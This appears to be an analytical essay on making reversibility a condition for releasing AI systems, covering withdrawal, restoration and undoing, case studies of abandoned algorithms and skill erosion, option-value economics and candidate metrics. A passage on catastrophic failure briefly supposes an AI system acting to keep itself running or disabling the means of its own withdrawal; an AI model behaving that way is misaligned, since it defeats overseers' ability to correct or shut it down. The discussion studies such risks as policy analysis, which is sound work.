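# Reversibility as a Condition for Releasing AI Systems: Can the Metrics Resist Gaming Without Blocking Useful Deployment?

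## What it means to reverse an AI deployment

A reversibility gate is a rule that allows the release of an AI system only if measurements show that people could later reverse the release at acceptable cost. It is one kind of release gate, a test that a system must pass before anyone may deploy it or expand its deployment. Deploying a system means making it available for real use, inside or outside the organisation that built it, so a laboratory that gives a new model to its own staff has deployed it.

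Release gates are not new. Under the scheme in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, a governance body tests an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files or making payments) before each deployment or major update, and the agent's risk tier determines which gates apply. Those tests concern the agent's capabilities and risks. A reversibility gate would also examine which people and institutions come to rely on a system and what would happen to them without it.

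"Reversing" an AI deployment can mean switching the model off, getting the work done without it, or repairing any damage it has already done.

### Withdrawal, restoration and undoing

An invented example shows how these differ. A hospital group handled 1,000 referrals a day before it adopted an AI system, and it handles 1,500 with the system. Two years later, the group can still switch the system off within an hour. But its staff can now handle only 700 referrals a day without it, and switching it off does not undo the wrong referrals it has already made.

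Withdrawal means ending access to a deployed model, or returning to an earlier version of it. The hospital group can do this easily.

Restoration means users can again do the work at least as well as they did before they adopted the model. The hospital's target is therefore 1,000 referrals a day, not the 1,500 it handled with the model, because nobody expects it to keep the gains from a tool it has given up. It falls 300 short of that target, but hiring and retraining might close the gap, so restoration depends partly on how long recovery takes and what it costs.

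Undoing means removing the effects the model has had on people, decisions and institutions. The group would have to find the wrongly referred patients and refer them again. The delay may have harmed some of them in ways that a new referral cannot repair.

Success in one of these is weak evidence of success in the others. The group could retrain its staff to handle 1,000 referrals a day without reviewing any old cases, or it could correct every old case while its staff could still handle only 700 referrals a day.

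Undoing is the most demanding of the three. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) helps to explain why by examining a much smaller problem, how to reverse a single action by an AI agent exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever took the action must have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A wrong referral fails the last condition as soon as a clinic acts on it. After that, only compensation is possible, and it leaves some difference behind.

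Restoring an earlier state can also destroy things worth keeping. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes a second writer had made in the meantime. The hospital group would have the same problem on a larger scale, because returning to its patient records of two years ago would erase everything recorded about patients' care since then.

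### A withdrawal that left the staff unable to do the work

An accounting firm in Northern Europe faced a problem similar to the hospital's. For seven years its accountants relied on a specialised program for fixed assets, which are buildings, machines and other long-lived property whose value a company writes down each year. The firm then dropped the program to simplify its IT systems. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found from 25 interviews that the firm's accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand.

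Some of the damage took a long time to show. The old program had allocated depreciation differences without the accountants realising that this step was necessary. The firm left it out of the replacement system as a "luxury feature". *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that, as one accountant recalled, a year went by before anyone noticed.

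The accountants recovered, but the process was laborious and depended partly on what was left of the withdrawn system. They copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, checked new calculations against the customer data the program still held, wrote manuals and went on courses. For the hardest cases, they bought advice from the company that had sold them the program. One accountant, who used to do mainly general bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. An organisation that uses a model on someone else's servers may have no old forms or data to consult after the model is withdrawn.

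This evidence comes from a single firm, and the 2018 paper relies on only three accountants who had worked there under both systems. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm used the program, with the earlier one giving more than a decade. Accounting software that applies tax rules is also very different from a modern AI model. Still, the case helps define restoration, because one of the three accountants had never handled fixed assets before the program arrived and so had no lost skill to recover. Restoration should therefore mean recovering the organisation's ability to do the work, regardless of who in it has the skill.

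### What happens to decisions already made

The broadest evidence on what happens to a system's past decisions comes from *The Fall of an Algorithm*, in which Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. The algorithms ranged from sets of hand-written rules to machine-learning models. The team gathered candidate cases from research papers, three databases of AI incidents, conversations with experts and extra searches outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered many fields and had left enough of a public record to reconstruct, and stopped adding cases once new ones brought no new themes. They then built a timeline for each case from news reports, court documents and similar material, and sorted the events into phases, from the first discovery of a problem to what they call the algorithm's "death".

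Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time the researchers wrote. The other 16 were still in use.

Owners who abandoned a system after deployment usually left its past decisions standing. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at résumés that an algorithm had rejected, and Oregon, which dropped a tool for screening child-welfare calls, did not reopen closed investigations. In Arkansas, three people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had severely cut won a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got no compensation. Idaho is one of the few exceptions. A settlement there guaranteed that people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets. Winning it took their lawyers 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert fees.

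These cases show a pattern, but they cannot be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers chose them for variety and documentation. The researchers would also have missed any correction that the press did not report. The figure of 24 overstates the extent of withdrawal, because Johnson and colleagues counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. Palo Alto, for example, ended its contract with the predictive-policing company PredPol, while dozens of other American cities kept theirs.

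The sample also leans towards scandals. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, point out that the 2024 study looks mainly at systems that people opposed because of harm. They searched an incident database of 2,109 entries and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of them abandoned after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in most cases. But when the researchers surveyed practitioners, the most common reasons for abandonment were technical difficulties, lack of resources and internal politics. Withdrawals for ordinary reasons, like the accounting firm's, are probably much more common than the public record suggests, and much less is known about what they leave behind.

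### The algorithmic imprint

One of the apparently full reversals in the 2024 study is the exam-grading algorithm of 2020, which the exam boards withdrew before reissuing the grades worldwide. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined the same episode in Bangladesh and found that part of the algorithm's influence had survived.

The exams were A levels, British school-leaving qualifications that students take in more than 160 countries. When the pandemic forced the boards to cancel them, the boards put together grades in three steps:

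- Teachers estimated a grade for each student from past work.
- Teachers ranked the students in each subject, with no ties allowed.
- An algorithm adjusted the results, using among other things how earlier students at the same school had done.

The results came out on 11 August 2020 and set off protests in many countries. Six days later the Cambridge board rescinded all its grades and promised that no student would get less than the teacher's estimate. All 33 students in the study ended up with the same or better grades.

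But the boards had removed only the last step. The ban on ties existed because the algorithm needed a strict ranking as input, and teachers had chosen their grades with that ranking in mind. Nobody regraded the students from scratch. All 14 teachers told the researchers that they would have graded differently without the ranking.

Ehsan and colleagues call this remainder the algorithmic imprint, meaning the marks that a system leaves on data, organisations and people even after its removal. It can begin to form before the system produces any output, because people rearrange their work to supply what it needs.

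The study covers only one country, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint to the participants, and the teachers were asked what they would have done. Nobody measured how much the ranking changed any student's grade, so the effect could be small. Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute, because deleting an algorithm does not change the inputs that people produced to suit it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal left far heavier damage. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the consequences, drawing on official and human-rights investigations. The authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 instances, youth-protection services took children from their homes as an indirect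 result. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, well after the tax administration had stopped using the algorithm.

Johnson and colleagues report that the government paid €30,000 to all the falsely accused families, but Frimpong cites government reports from 2021 that payments had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims. The two accounts may describe different dates. Either way, compensation did not reverse the harm, since money cannot give families back the years they spent in debt or apart.

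The lasting effects of a withdrawn AI system are often unknown. Amazon developed an experimental hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned it after finding that it marked down women's résumés. Frimpong notes that no independent audit took place and that Amazon has published no review of the aftermath. Nobody knows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judge applicants.

### Open weights: when even withdrawal is impossible

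In all these cases somebody could at least turn the system off. Even that is impossible once a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves, are openly released, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use, cut off an abusive customer, repair a safeguard or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this for that copy. The new holder can alter the model, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer knowing.

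Deleting the original copy of a downloadable model does not help much. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a real obstacle to casual misusers. But determined people can still find a copy if anyone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere, and there is no way to roll back every copy. A developer can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it.

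Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, a company that helped write the framework, publishes open models itself. They also observe that many existing risk procedures assume the developer can restrict access or roll back a release, and so fail for open weights. The largest models need a lot of hardware and expertise to run, which limits who could misuse a copy but does not help the developer recall it.

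Whether an open-weight model can be withdrawn also depends on who is trying to withdraw it. If the hospital group ran such a model on its own machines, it could still delete its copy within the hour, but the developer could not force it to. Nor could the developer take the model away by closing down or changing its prices. The developer's inability to recall the model might therefore matter little to the hospital group, which could keep using it or stop. This does not settle whether a gate should block open-weight releases.

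### What a gate could require

Withdrawal is the easiest of the three to demand and to test, at least for a model that its developer hosts. But a written plan is weak evidence that withdrawal will work. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) explains that a rollback that is possible in principle can fail when someone needs it because the stored state has become corrupted, other software is no longer compatible with the old version, or the operators act too late. Even a rollback that works perfectly restores only the system itself. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) notes that restoring a self-modifying agent's earlier configuration does not undo irreversible actions it has already taken outside itself.

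A test of restoration before the first release can measure only the starting point. Anything later is a forecast of how people will change. The hospital group would have passed any such test the day before it adopted the model, because its staff were handling 1,000 referrals a day without it. The drop to 700 came during two years of use. If the gate also applies before each wider deployment, the hospital group could test its staff again along the way, though some of the loss may already have happened by then.

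It is harder still to judge in advance whether an action can be undone, even a single one. Waghmare and Sufi published draft ratings of how reversible 536 software tools are. One of them reviewed 148 of the ratings and agreed with 75, but thought 67 of the tools were harder to reverse than rated and six were easier. This is a weak test, since he mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. But direct experiments also found an exception to a rating, in which a standard command for reversing a saved change in a code repository did not restore everything when a merge was pending. Few researchers seem to work on the problem. Of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any form of rollback, and that count includes easy cases such as reverting a stored fact. Fewer still offer a way to reverse an effect outside the system, such as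 a payment.

A hospital deployment involves thousands of such effects, and people adapt to the system in ways that no one has written down. Anyone who wants to make reversibility a condition of release therefore has to work out which of withdrawal, restoration and undoing that condition could require, and whether anyone could measure it before release.

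## The case for making reversibility a condition of release

The argument for a reversibility gate has four premises:

1. Some serious faults in AI systems appear only in use.
2. Withdrawing a faulty system in time limits the loss.
3. People can judge before release how reversible a deployment will be.
4. A gate would change what developers build, so that more systems become easy to withdraw.

The first two premises explain why reversible deployments are desirable, but they do not justify a gate by themselves. A regulator who cannot measure reversibility in advance has nothing to base a decision on, and developers might respond to a gate by raising their scores and changing nothing else. The last two premises therefore depend on evidence about metrics, gaming and the record of similar rules. The reasoning behind the first two is older than modern AI and comes from the study of technology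 and environmental economics.

### Faults that appear only in use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change entrenchment. For AI, entrenchment means that a deployed system becomes harder and more expensive to withdraw over time.

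Collingridge's answer was to rely less on forecasts of harm and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his criteria. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and remedy it quickly, at what he called a low control cost. Alternatives should remain available, and if nobody knows what a remedy would cost, the better option is the one with the least money sunk in it. A reversibility gate follows the same approach because it examines a property the deployment has now and does not require anyone to predict which harm will occur.

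Collingridge also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. These signs fit AI less well. A hospital group that subscribes to a model on someone else's servers builds nothing large and can start within days, so by these signs its decision looks easy to correct. The accounting firm's program would have looked easy to correct too, but it was hard to give up because the accountants had lost skill, and loss of skill is not on Collingridge's list.

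The cases so far give mixed evidence on whether serious faults appear only in use. Protests over the 2020 exam grades began once students had their results, and the accounting firm took a year to notice a missing step. Most of the abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh found had already reached deployment, but a database of incidents will contain few systems that failed quietly in testing. Testing clearly catches some serious faults, since Amazon found the bias in its hiring tool while the tool was still experimental.

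Testing before release is likely to miss some harms. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and work it into social and economic life. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that laboratory testing works well when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as it roughly does for drugs and building materials, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial might show that students who use a model find it harder to stay motivated, but not how schools would later change their teaching and exams, or whether students would then be better or worse off.

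In *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans gives two historical examples, both invented by Thomas Midgley Jr. One was a lead additive that made petrol engines run better but poisoned people. The other was Freon, a chemical for refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, after they were in wide use.

But widespread use does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a fault. Genus and Stirling describe how, in the 1930s, one leading authority's findings on lead came to set the official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Collingridge worried about this because the experts who know most about a technology often work for the organisations that promote it. So the first premise should say that use can reveal faults that testing misses, provided somebody independent is looking for them.

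Later writers have criticised Collingridge for dividing a technology's life too sharply into early and late stages, because people can also change the technology in between. That is a reason to repeat the reversibility test each time a deployment expands.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists had already found a way to put a value on flexibility, which Collingridge did not do. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published work on irreversible decisions made by people who expect to know more later, as did Claude Henry. The standard example is whether to build on wild land.

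Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the model, with two periods. In an invented example, building on a valley would bring a benefit of 10 in the second period. Leaving it wild would bring 30 if a valuable plant is found there, which has a one-in-four chance, and nothing otherwise. The wild valley is worth 7.5 on average, so anyone who had to decide today would build and expect 10. But someone who can wait until the search for the plant is over will leave the valley wild if the plant is found and build if it is not, for an expected benefit of 30 × ¼ + 10 × ¾ = 15.

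The difference of 5 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Building in the first period gives up that value, so building early makes sense only if it brings at least 5 more in that period than leaving the land alone.

In general, if *B* and *W* are the uncertain future benefits of building and of leaving the land wild, and E stands for the average over what might happen, then

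option value = E[max(*B*, *W*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*W*]).

The first term is what people get on average if they choose after learning the facts, and the second is what they get on average if they choose beforehand. The first is never smaller, so option value is never negative, even if no one dislikes risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the model to a perennial wild relative of corn from a mountainous part of Mexico. The expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from developing its habitat and $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, the option value was $328 million, and development should have gone ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. Fisher and Hanemann made up several of the inputs, so the figure illustrates the method and is not a valuation of the plant. Still, the example shows that an option can be worth a lot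 even when people will probably never use it.

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking that step. The chance to learn is easy to overlook with AI. A developer that could withdraw a model within an hour, but doesn't monitor how the model affects its users, won't learn when it has reason to withdraw it.

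Economists have mostly used option value to argue for waiting, but supporters of a reversibility gate use it to argue for releasing models in ways that people can later reverse. Like holding a model back, a reversible release keeps the choice open, and it also lets people benefit in the meantime. How much difference this makes depends on the size of the benefits and harms, and on how people learn about them.

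### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Gans combines these pieces in a two-period model of AI adoption. In the first period, society chooses how widely to adopt a system, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability *p* the system is harmful, and then full adoption also does damage *d* in each period, where *d* is greater than *b*. Partial adoption reduces both in proportion. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second period counts compared with the first.

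The central assumption is that, if the system is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out by the end of the first period equals the level of adoption. People always discover the harm if everyone adopts the system, half the time if half of users do, and never if no one does.

Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, it would make sense to adopt when the benefit exceeds the expected damage, which means when *p* is below *b*/*d*, or 0.33.

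**If adoption is reversible**, society can adopt fully, learn the truth and withdraw a harmful system before the second period. The first period brings *b* − *pd* on average. The second brings *b* if the system proved safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, and zero if society withdrew it. The total is

*b* − *pd* + δ(1 − *p*)*b*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9 / 3.9, or about 0.49. Partial adoption here would reduce the first-period damage, the benefit and the chance of discovering the harm in the same proportion, so full adoption is best whenever some adoption is better than none.

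So it can be worth releasing a system that is expected to do more harm than good at first. With *p* = 0.4, the expected loss in the first period is 0.2. But society has a 60 per cent chance of finding that the system is safe and enjoying the full benefit afterwards. That chance is worth 0.54 today, so the expected net gain is 0.34.

**If adoption is irreversible**, adoption in the second period cannot be lower than in the first. Suppose society adopts at level *x*. If the system is harmful and people find out, they are stuck at *x*. If they do not find out, the lack of bad news encourages them to adopt fully. The expected total is

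*x*(*b* − *pd*) + δ[(1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(*d* − *b*)(1 − *x* + *x*²)].

The level that makes this largest is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *pd*) / (2δ*p*(*d* − *b*)),

or full adoption where the formula gives more than 1. It reaches 1 when *p* equals *b* / ((1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*), which is 1 / 4.8, or about 0.21. Above that probability society should adopt only in part, so as to learn something without getting stuck with too much. At *p* = 0.33 the best level is exactly one half. Once *p* passes about 0.37, even the best partial adoption is worse than none.

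| Chance of harm | Best adoption if reversible | Expected payoff | Best adoption if irreversible | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | full | 1.51 | full | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | full | 1.12 | full | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | full | 0.73 | 59% | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | full | 0.34 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The ability to withdraw a system is most valuable in the middle of this range, adding about 0.45 when the chance of harm is around 0.3. It adds much less for a system that is almost certainly safe, and nothing for one too dangerous to release even if it could be withdrawn. On these numbers, a gate would do little good if regulators applied it to every minor AI product.

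These thresholds differ from some in Gans's 2024 draft. For the reversible case, Gans gives the correct payoff but makes a sign error in the threshold, writing the denominator as *d* − δ*b* instead of *d* + δ*b*. With the numbers above, releasing a system with a 90 per cent chance of being harmful would be the better choice under the draft's threshold. For the irreversible case, he sets the upper limit for partial adoption at 0.42 because he does not check whether adopting nothing would be better. The errors do not affect the general argument, and the published article in *Economic Policy* (Gans 2025) reaches the same broad conclusions.

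The model treats reversibility as all-or-nothing and assumes that withdrawal returns users to where they started, without loss. The hospital group would end up worse off, because its staff can no longer do as much without the system as they once could. The lock-in loss, *c*, is the amount by which users are worse off after withdrawal than they were before adoption. It adds δ*c* to the denominator of the reversible threshold. If *c* equals one period's benefit, full adoption beats no adoption only up to a probability of 0.40, down from 0.49.

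In the model, people also always notice the harm after full adoption and always manage to withdraw the system. If they succeeded only half the time, the threshold would again fall to 0.40. If they never succeeded, it would fall to 0.33, the same as with no learning.

Withdrawal also does not recover anything already lost. The damage in the first period stays in the sum however quickly society acts afterwards, which is why the second premise says "in time". The exam boards withdrew their grades within a week, while the Dutch tax administration used its fraud-detection algorithm for years and did far more lasting damage. The two cases differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difference in damage was due to speed. But an earlier withdrawal would have spared the families whom the Dutch algorithm flagged in its later years.

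Even a quick withdrawal may do little about some harms. *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI regulation, names three for which restoration can fail: false information that has spread, reputations destroyed by AI-generated defamation, and jobs lost to large-scale automation. It proposes an explicit threshold of irreversibility above which regulators would require extra safeguards in advance. The second premise is therefore strongest for faults that do damage gradually, through continued use, and weakest for faults that do it all at once or start a process that continues without the system.

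### Whether people learn from use or from time

Gans wrote partly in reply to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who reached a much more cautious conclusion. Their *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, only some sectors can switch back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

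In their model, learning depends on time, not on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the current chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that the sector could not switch back and by the cost of being stuck.

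Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology will then be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, but almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain these inputs are.

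This argument for delay is also an argument for reversibility. If only one sector in twenty would get stuck, instead of one in two, and everything else stayed the same, the same formula would put full adoption at about 15 years in the slower-growth case and about 24 in the faster one. As the chance of getting stuck approaches zero, the reason to wait disappears, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better than the old.

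Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that reversibility justifies earlier adoption, but they disagree about whether early adoption teaches anything. This matters for the 0.49 threshold because if people learned just as much from laboratory work, there would be no reason to accept an expected loss in the first period, and the threshold for releasing a reversible system immediately would drop back to 0.33. The case for immediate release between 0.33 and 0.49 therefore depends on the first premise.

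The disagreement has a long history. Writing about wild land, Fisher and Hanemann called it a "very important assumption" that learning did not depend on development. The assumption suited their example, because botanists learn about a rare plant by studying it, and building over its habitat would teach them nothing. But people learn about AI models partly by using them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this at the end of their paper, saying that early adoption might help people learn about misuse and safe use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

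Both kinds of learning probably matter. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model and derives from it a cap on how fast a developer may scale up. The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, so neither a large short trial nor a small long one would reveal them. The accountants' loss of skill may have been one such effect. These effects are awkward for a gate because the system becomes entrenched while the fault is still undiscovered.

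A small trial is the obvious compromise between releasing an AI system and holding it back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a company's decision about AI as a choice between deploying, waiting and running a pilot. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs something, but the company learns from it and can still decide against full deployment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar approach for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use what they had learned to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. Such a plan works only if the system can still be withdrawn at the second stage, which a reversibility gate would check.

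Acemoglu and Lensman give a reason to doubt that developers would choose reversibility without a gate. A firm that adopts a new technology gets the extra output but bears only part of the damage from a disaster, so it adopts too early. They show that a tax on use could correct this, with each sector's tax proportional to the probability that the sector could not switch back. Such a tax is a serious alternative to a gate because it would make irreversible deployments more expensive without banning them, although a regulator would still have to estimate the same probability. In both models, however, developers cannot change the degree of reversibility, so neither model shows whether a gate or a tax would lead them to build systems that are easier to withdraw.

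### When the first serious failure could be the last

So far the harms have been ones that society survives and learns from. Some people who work on AI safety worry about failures so severe that nobody could recover from them. Engineers usually improve designs by studying what went wrong. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and later bridges are better. That method doesn't work if the first serious failure of a very capable AI system leaves nobody able to try again. Developers would then have to get such a system right the first time, without having seen it fail.

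If people can reverse an AI system's first serious failure, they can have another chance to get it right. With reversibility as a condition of release, developers would have to show that people could withdraw the system and recover, rather than prove in advance that it is safe. This may be easier, since proving safety in advance may be impossible.

Shu and Wei (2026) point out in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that tiny risks add up when a system acts very often. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the chances are independent, then a million actions have a 63 per cent chance of contributing to at least one. They would therefore bar AI systems from making irreversible decisions, controlling critical resources directly, or expanding their own powers without outside approval. Their main theorem assumes that these limits hold and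 concludes that humans stay in control, so it doesn't show how to make the limits hold, which is the hard part.

The catastrophic version of the argument has a similar weakness. A gate tests withdrawal under conditions that may be absent in the worst failures: nobody resists, the operators want to switch the system off and know they need to, their tools work, and they can take as long as the plan allows.

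Some failures may happen too fast for people to stop. If a system can do its damage in an hour and people take a day to notice, being able to switch it off in a minute won't prevent the damage. In other cases, people may meet resistance when they try to withdraw the system. Customers who depend on it may object, its owner may have too much money at stake, a government may want to keep it, or the system itself may act in ways that keep it running. A failure may also leave people unable to withdraw the system, for instance by disabling the equipment or institutions they would need to do so.

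A good average record of withdrawal may be misleading, because the failures that disable withdrawal are also the ones that matter most in the catastrophic case. Suppose that one release in a hundred fails seriously and that rehearsals of withdrawal succeed 95 per cent of the time. If serious failures are the ones that disable withdrawal, the share of releases that end in a failure nobody can reverse could be close to one in a hundred, and the rehearsals would not have revealed this. Multiplying the 1 per cent rate of serious failure by the 5 per cent of rehearsals that fail gives only one in 2,000, but that calculation assumes that withdrawal works as well during a serious failure as it does in a rehearsal.

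A misleading pass could make things worse, because people accept more risk from a system they believe they can withdraw. In Gans's model with a 40 per cent chance of harm, full release is worth 0.34 if withdrawal works. If withdrawal fails, it is worth −0.38, which is worse than releasing nothing. To break even, people would have to detect the harm and withdraw the system in about 53 per cent of harmful cases. That is a modest requirement for ordinary faults, but an orderly rehearsal gives little basis for estimating the success rate when a failure is fast or someone has a reason to prolong it. A developer that relies on reversibility to justify releasing a potentially catastrophic system would need separate evidence that people could still withdraw it while it was failing.

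## What the gate would measure and how its rule would work

The third premise in the case for a gate is that people can judge before release how reversible a deployment will be. To do that they need something to measure. Five candidate metrics cover most of what withdrawal, restoration and undoing involve:

- the time it takes to withdraw the model
- the number and depth of the systems that depend on it
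- the capacity of the fallback, meaning the staff, skills, tools or other models that would do the work without it
- the time and cost of restoration
- the share of the model's actions that nobody can undo

### What each metric can tell a regulator before release

Time to withdraw runs from the decision to end access until the last user has lost access or gone back to an earlier version. A developer that hosts its own model can rehearse a withdrawal before release and time it. NIST's *Measure*, part of the American standards agency's guidance on AI risk, already suggests that organisations report two similar figures, time to response and time to repair. A proper rehearsal also has to cover the other things that Lonkar says a full recovery may need, including the earlier settings, matching versions of the connected tools, and a way to restore any stored memory that the new version has changed.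 Nobody can know in advance how long a withdrawal would take during a real failure, with many more users than the rehearsal had.

Counting dependent systems is harder. If a hospital's booking system reads the model's referrals and its staffing system reads the bookings, the model has two dependent systems in a chain two links long. A new product has almost no dependent systems on the day of release, so the gate would have to rely on a forecast. Even later, the developer can see only some of them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied about a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents built on its models. It could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work, and it could see little of the wider systems its customers had built. Developers would therefore need their customers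 to count the dependent systems.

Fallback capacity is the amount of work an organisation could do without the model, as a share of what it did before adoption. At release this is usually 100 per cent, because the staff are still doing the work. Later, the organisation can measure it with a reversal drill, in which managers take the model away from some users. But a service that did not exist before the model has no earlier level to return to, so it would pass automatically, however much people had come to need it.

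Restoration also takes no time and costs nothing on the first day, so any useful figure is a forecast of hiring, retraining and outside help. The accounting firm's experience shows what to budget for, but one firm's experience is not enough to estimate the amounts. Where nobody can make a credible forecast, it seems right to follow NIST's general advice on AI risks and document what will not be measured and why.

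The share of actions that nobody can undo looks like the most technical of the five metrics, and a developer can estimate it before release from the tools the model may use. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes by their effects: no outside effect, an effect the agent can reverse exactly, one it can make good at a known cost, one that takes human help or open-ended effort to repair, and one that is irreversible. They put 115 of their 536 tools in the irreversible class, which is 21 per cent of all the tools and 57 per cent of the 203 that change anything.

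Anthropic's figure is far lower, with only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample appearing irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of the tools available and Anthropic's is a share of the actions taken, nearly half of which were in software engineering. Anthropic's model Claude classified each action in isolation. At 0.8 per cent, a million actions would include about 8,000 that appear irreversible, so a regulator would need the number of irreversible actions and their likely harm as well as the share.

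Whether a tool's effect is reversible also depends on context, so the tool's name is not enough to tell. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether unsaved text survives when someone closes a browser tab and reopens it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The order of actions can matter as well, since opening a web page is harmless until an agent has read private data that it could pass on through the page's address.

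### The hospital's scores

Suppose a regulator applies these metrics to the hospital group, with a limit for each. All the figures are invented.

| Metric | Limit | At launch | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Dependent systems | 5, in chains of up to 2 | 1, in a chain of 1 | 9, in chains of up to 4 |
| Fallback capacity | at least 90% | 100% | 70% |
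| Restoration | 3 months, €100,000 | none needed | 9 months, €450,000 |
| Referrals nobody can recall | at most 20% | 10% | 60% |

The restoration figures are based on the assumption that a trained clerk handles 20 referrals a day, so making up the missing 300 takes 15 more clerks. Hiring and training them takes nine months, and each earns €40,000 a year. The last row changes because the group at first held every non-urgent referral for a day so that staff could catch mistakes, but later dropped the delay for most patients to shorten waiting times.

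The group passes every metric at launch but fails four of the five after two years. It still passes on time to withdraw, the easiest metric to test, so a gate that measured only that would not detect the other failures.

At launch, nobody relies on the model yet, so its scores for dependent systems, fallback capacity and restoration provide little information. For these three metrics, a regulator has to use forecasts, measure again later, or do both.

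### Faults must come to light before entrenchment

A fast withdrawal is useful only if it comes early enough. The timing condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw < time to entrenchment,

where the time to entrenchment is how long it takes for the deployment to fail the gate's limits on restoration or fallback capacity.

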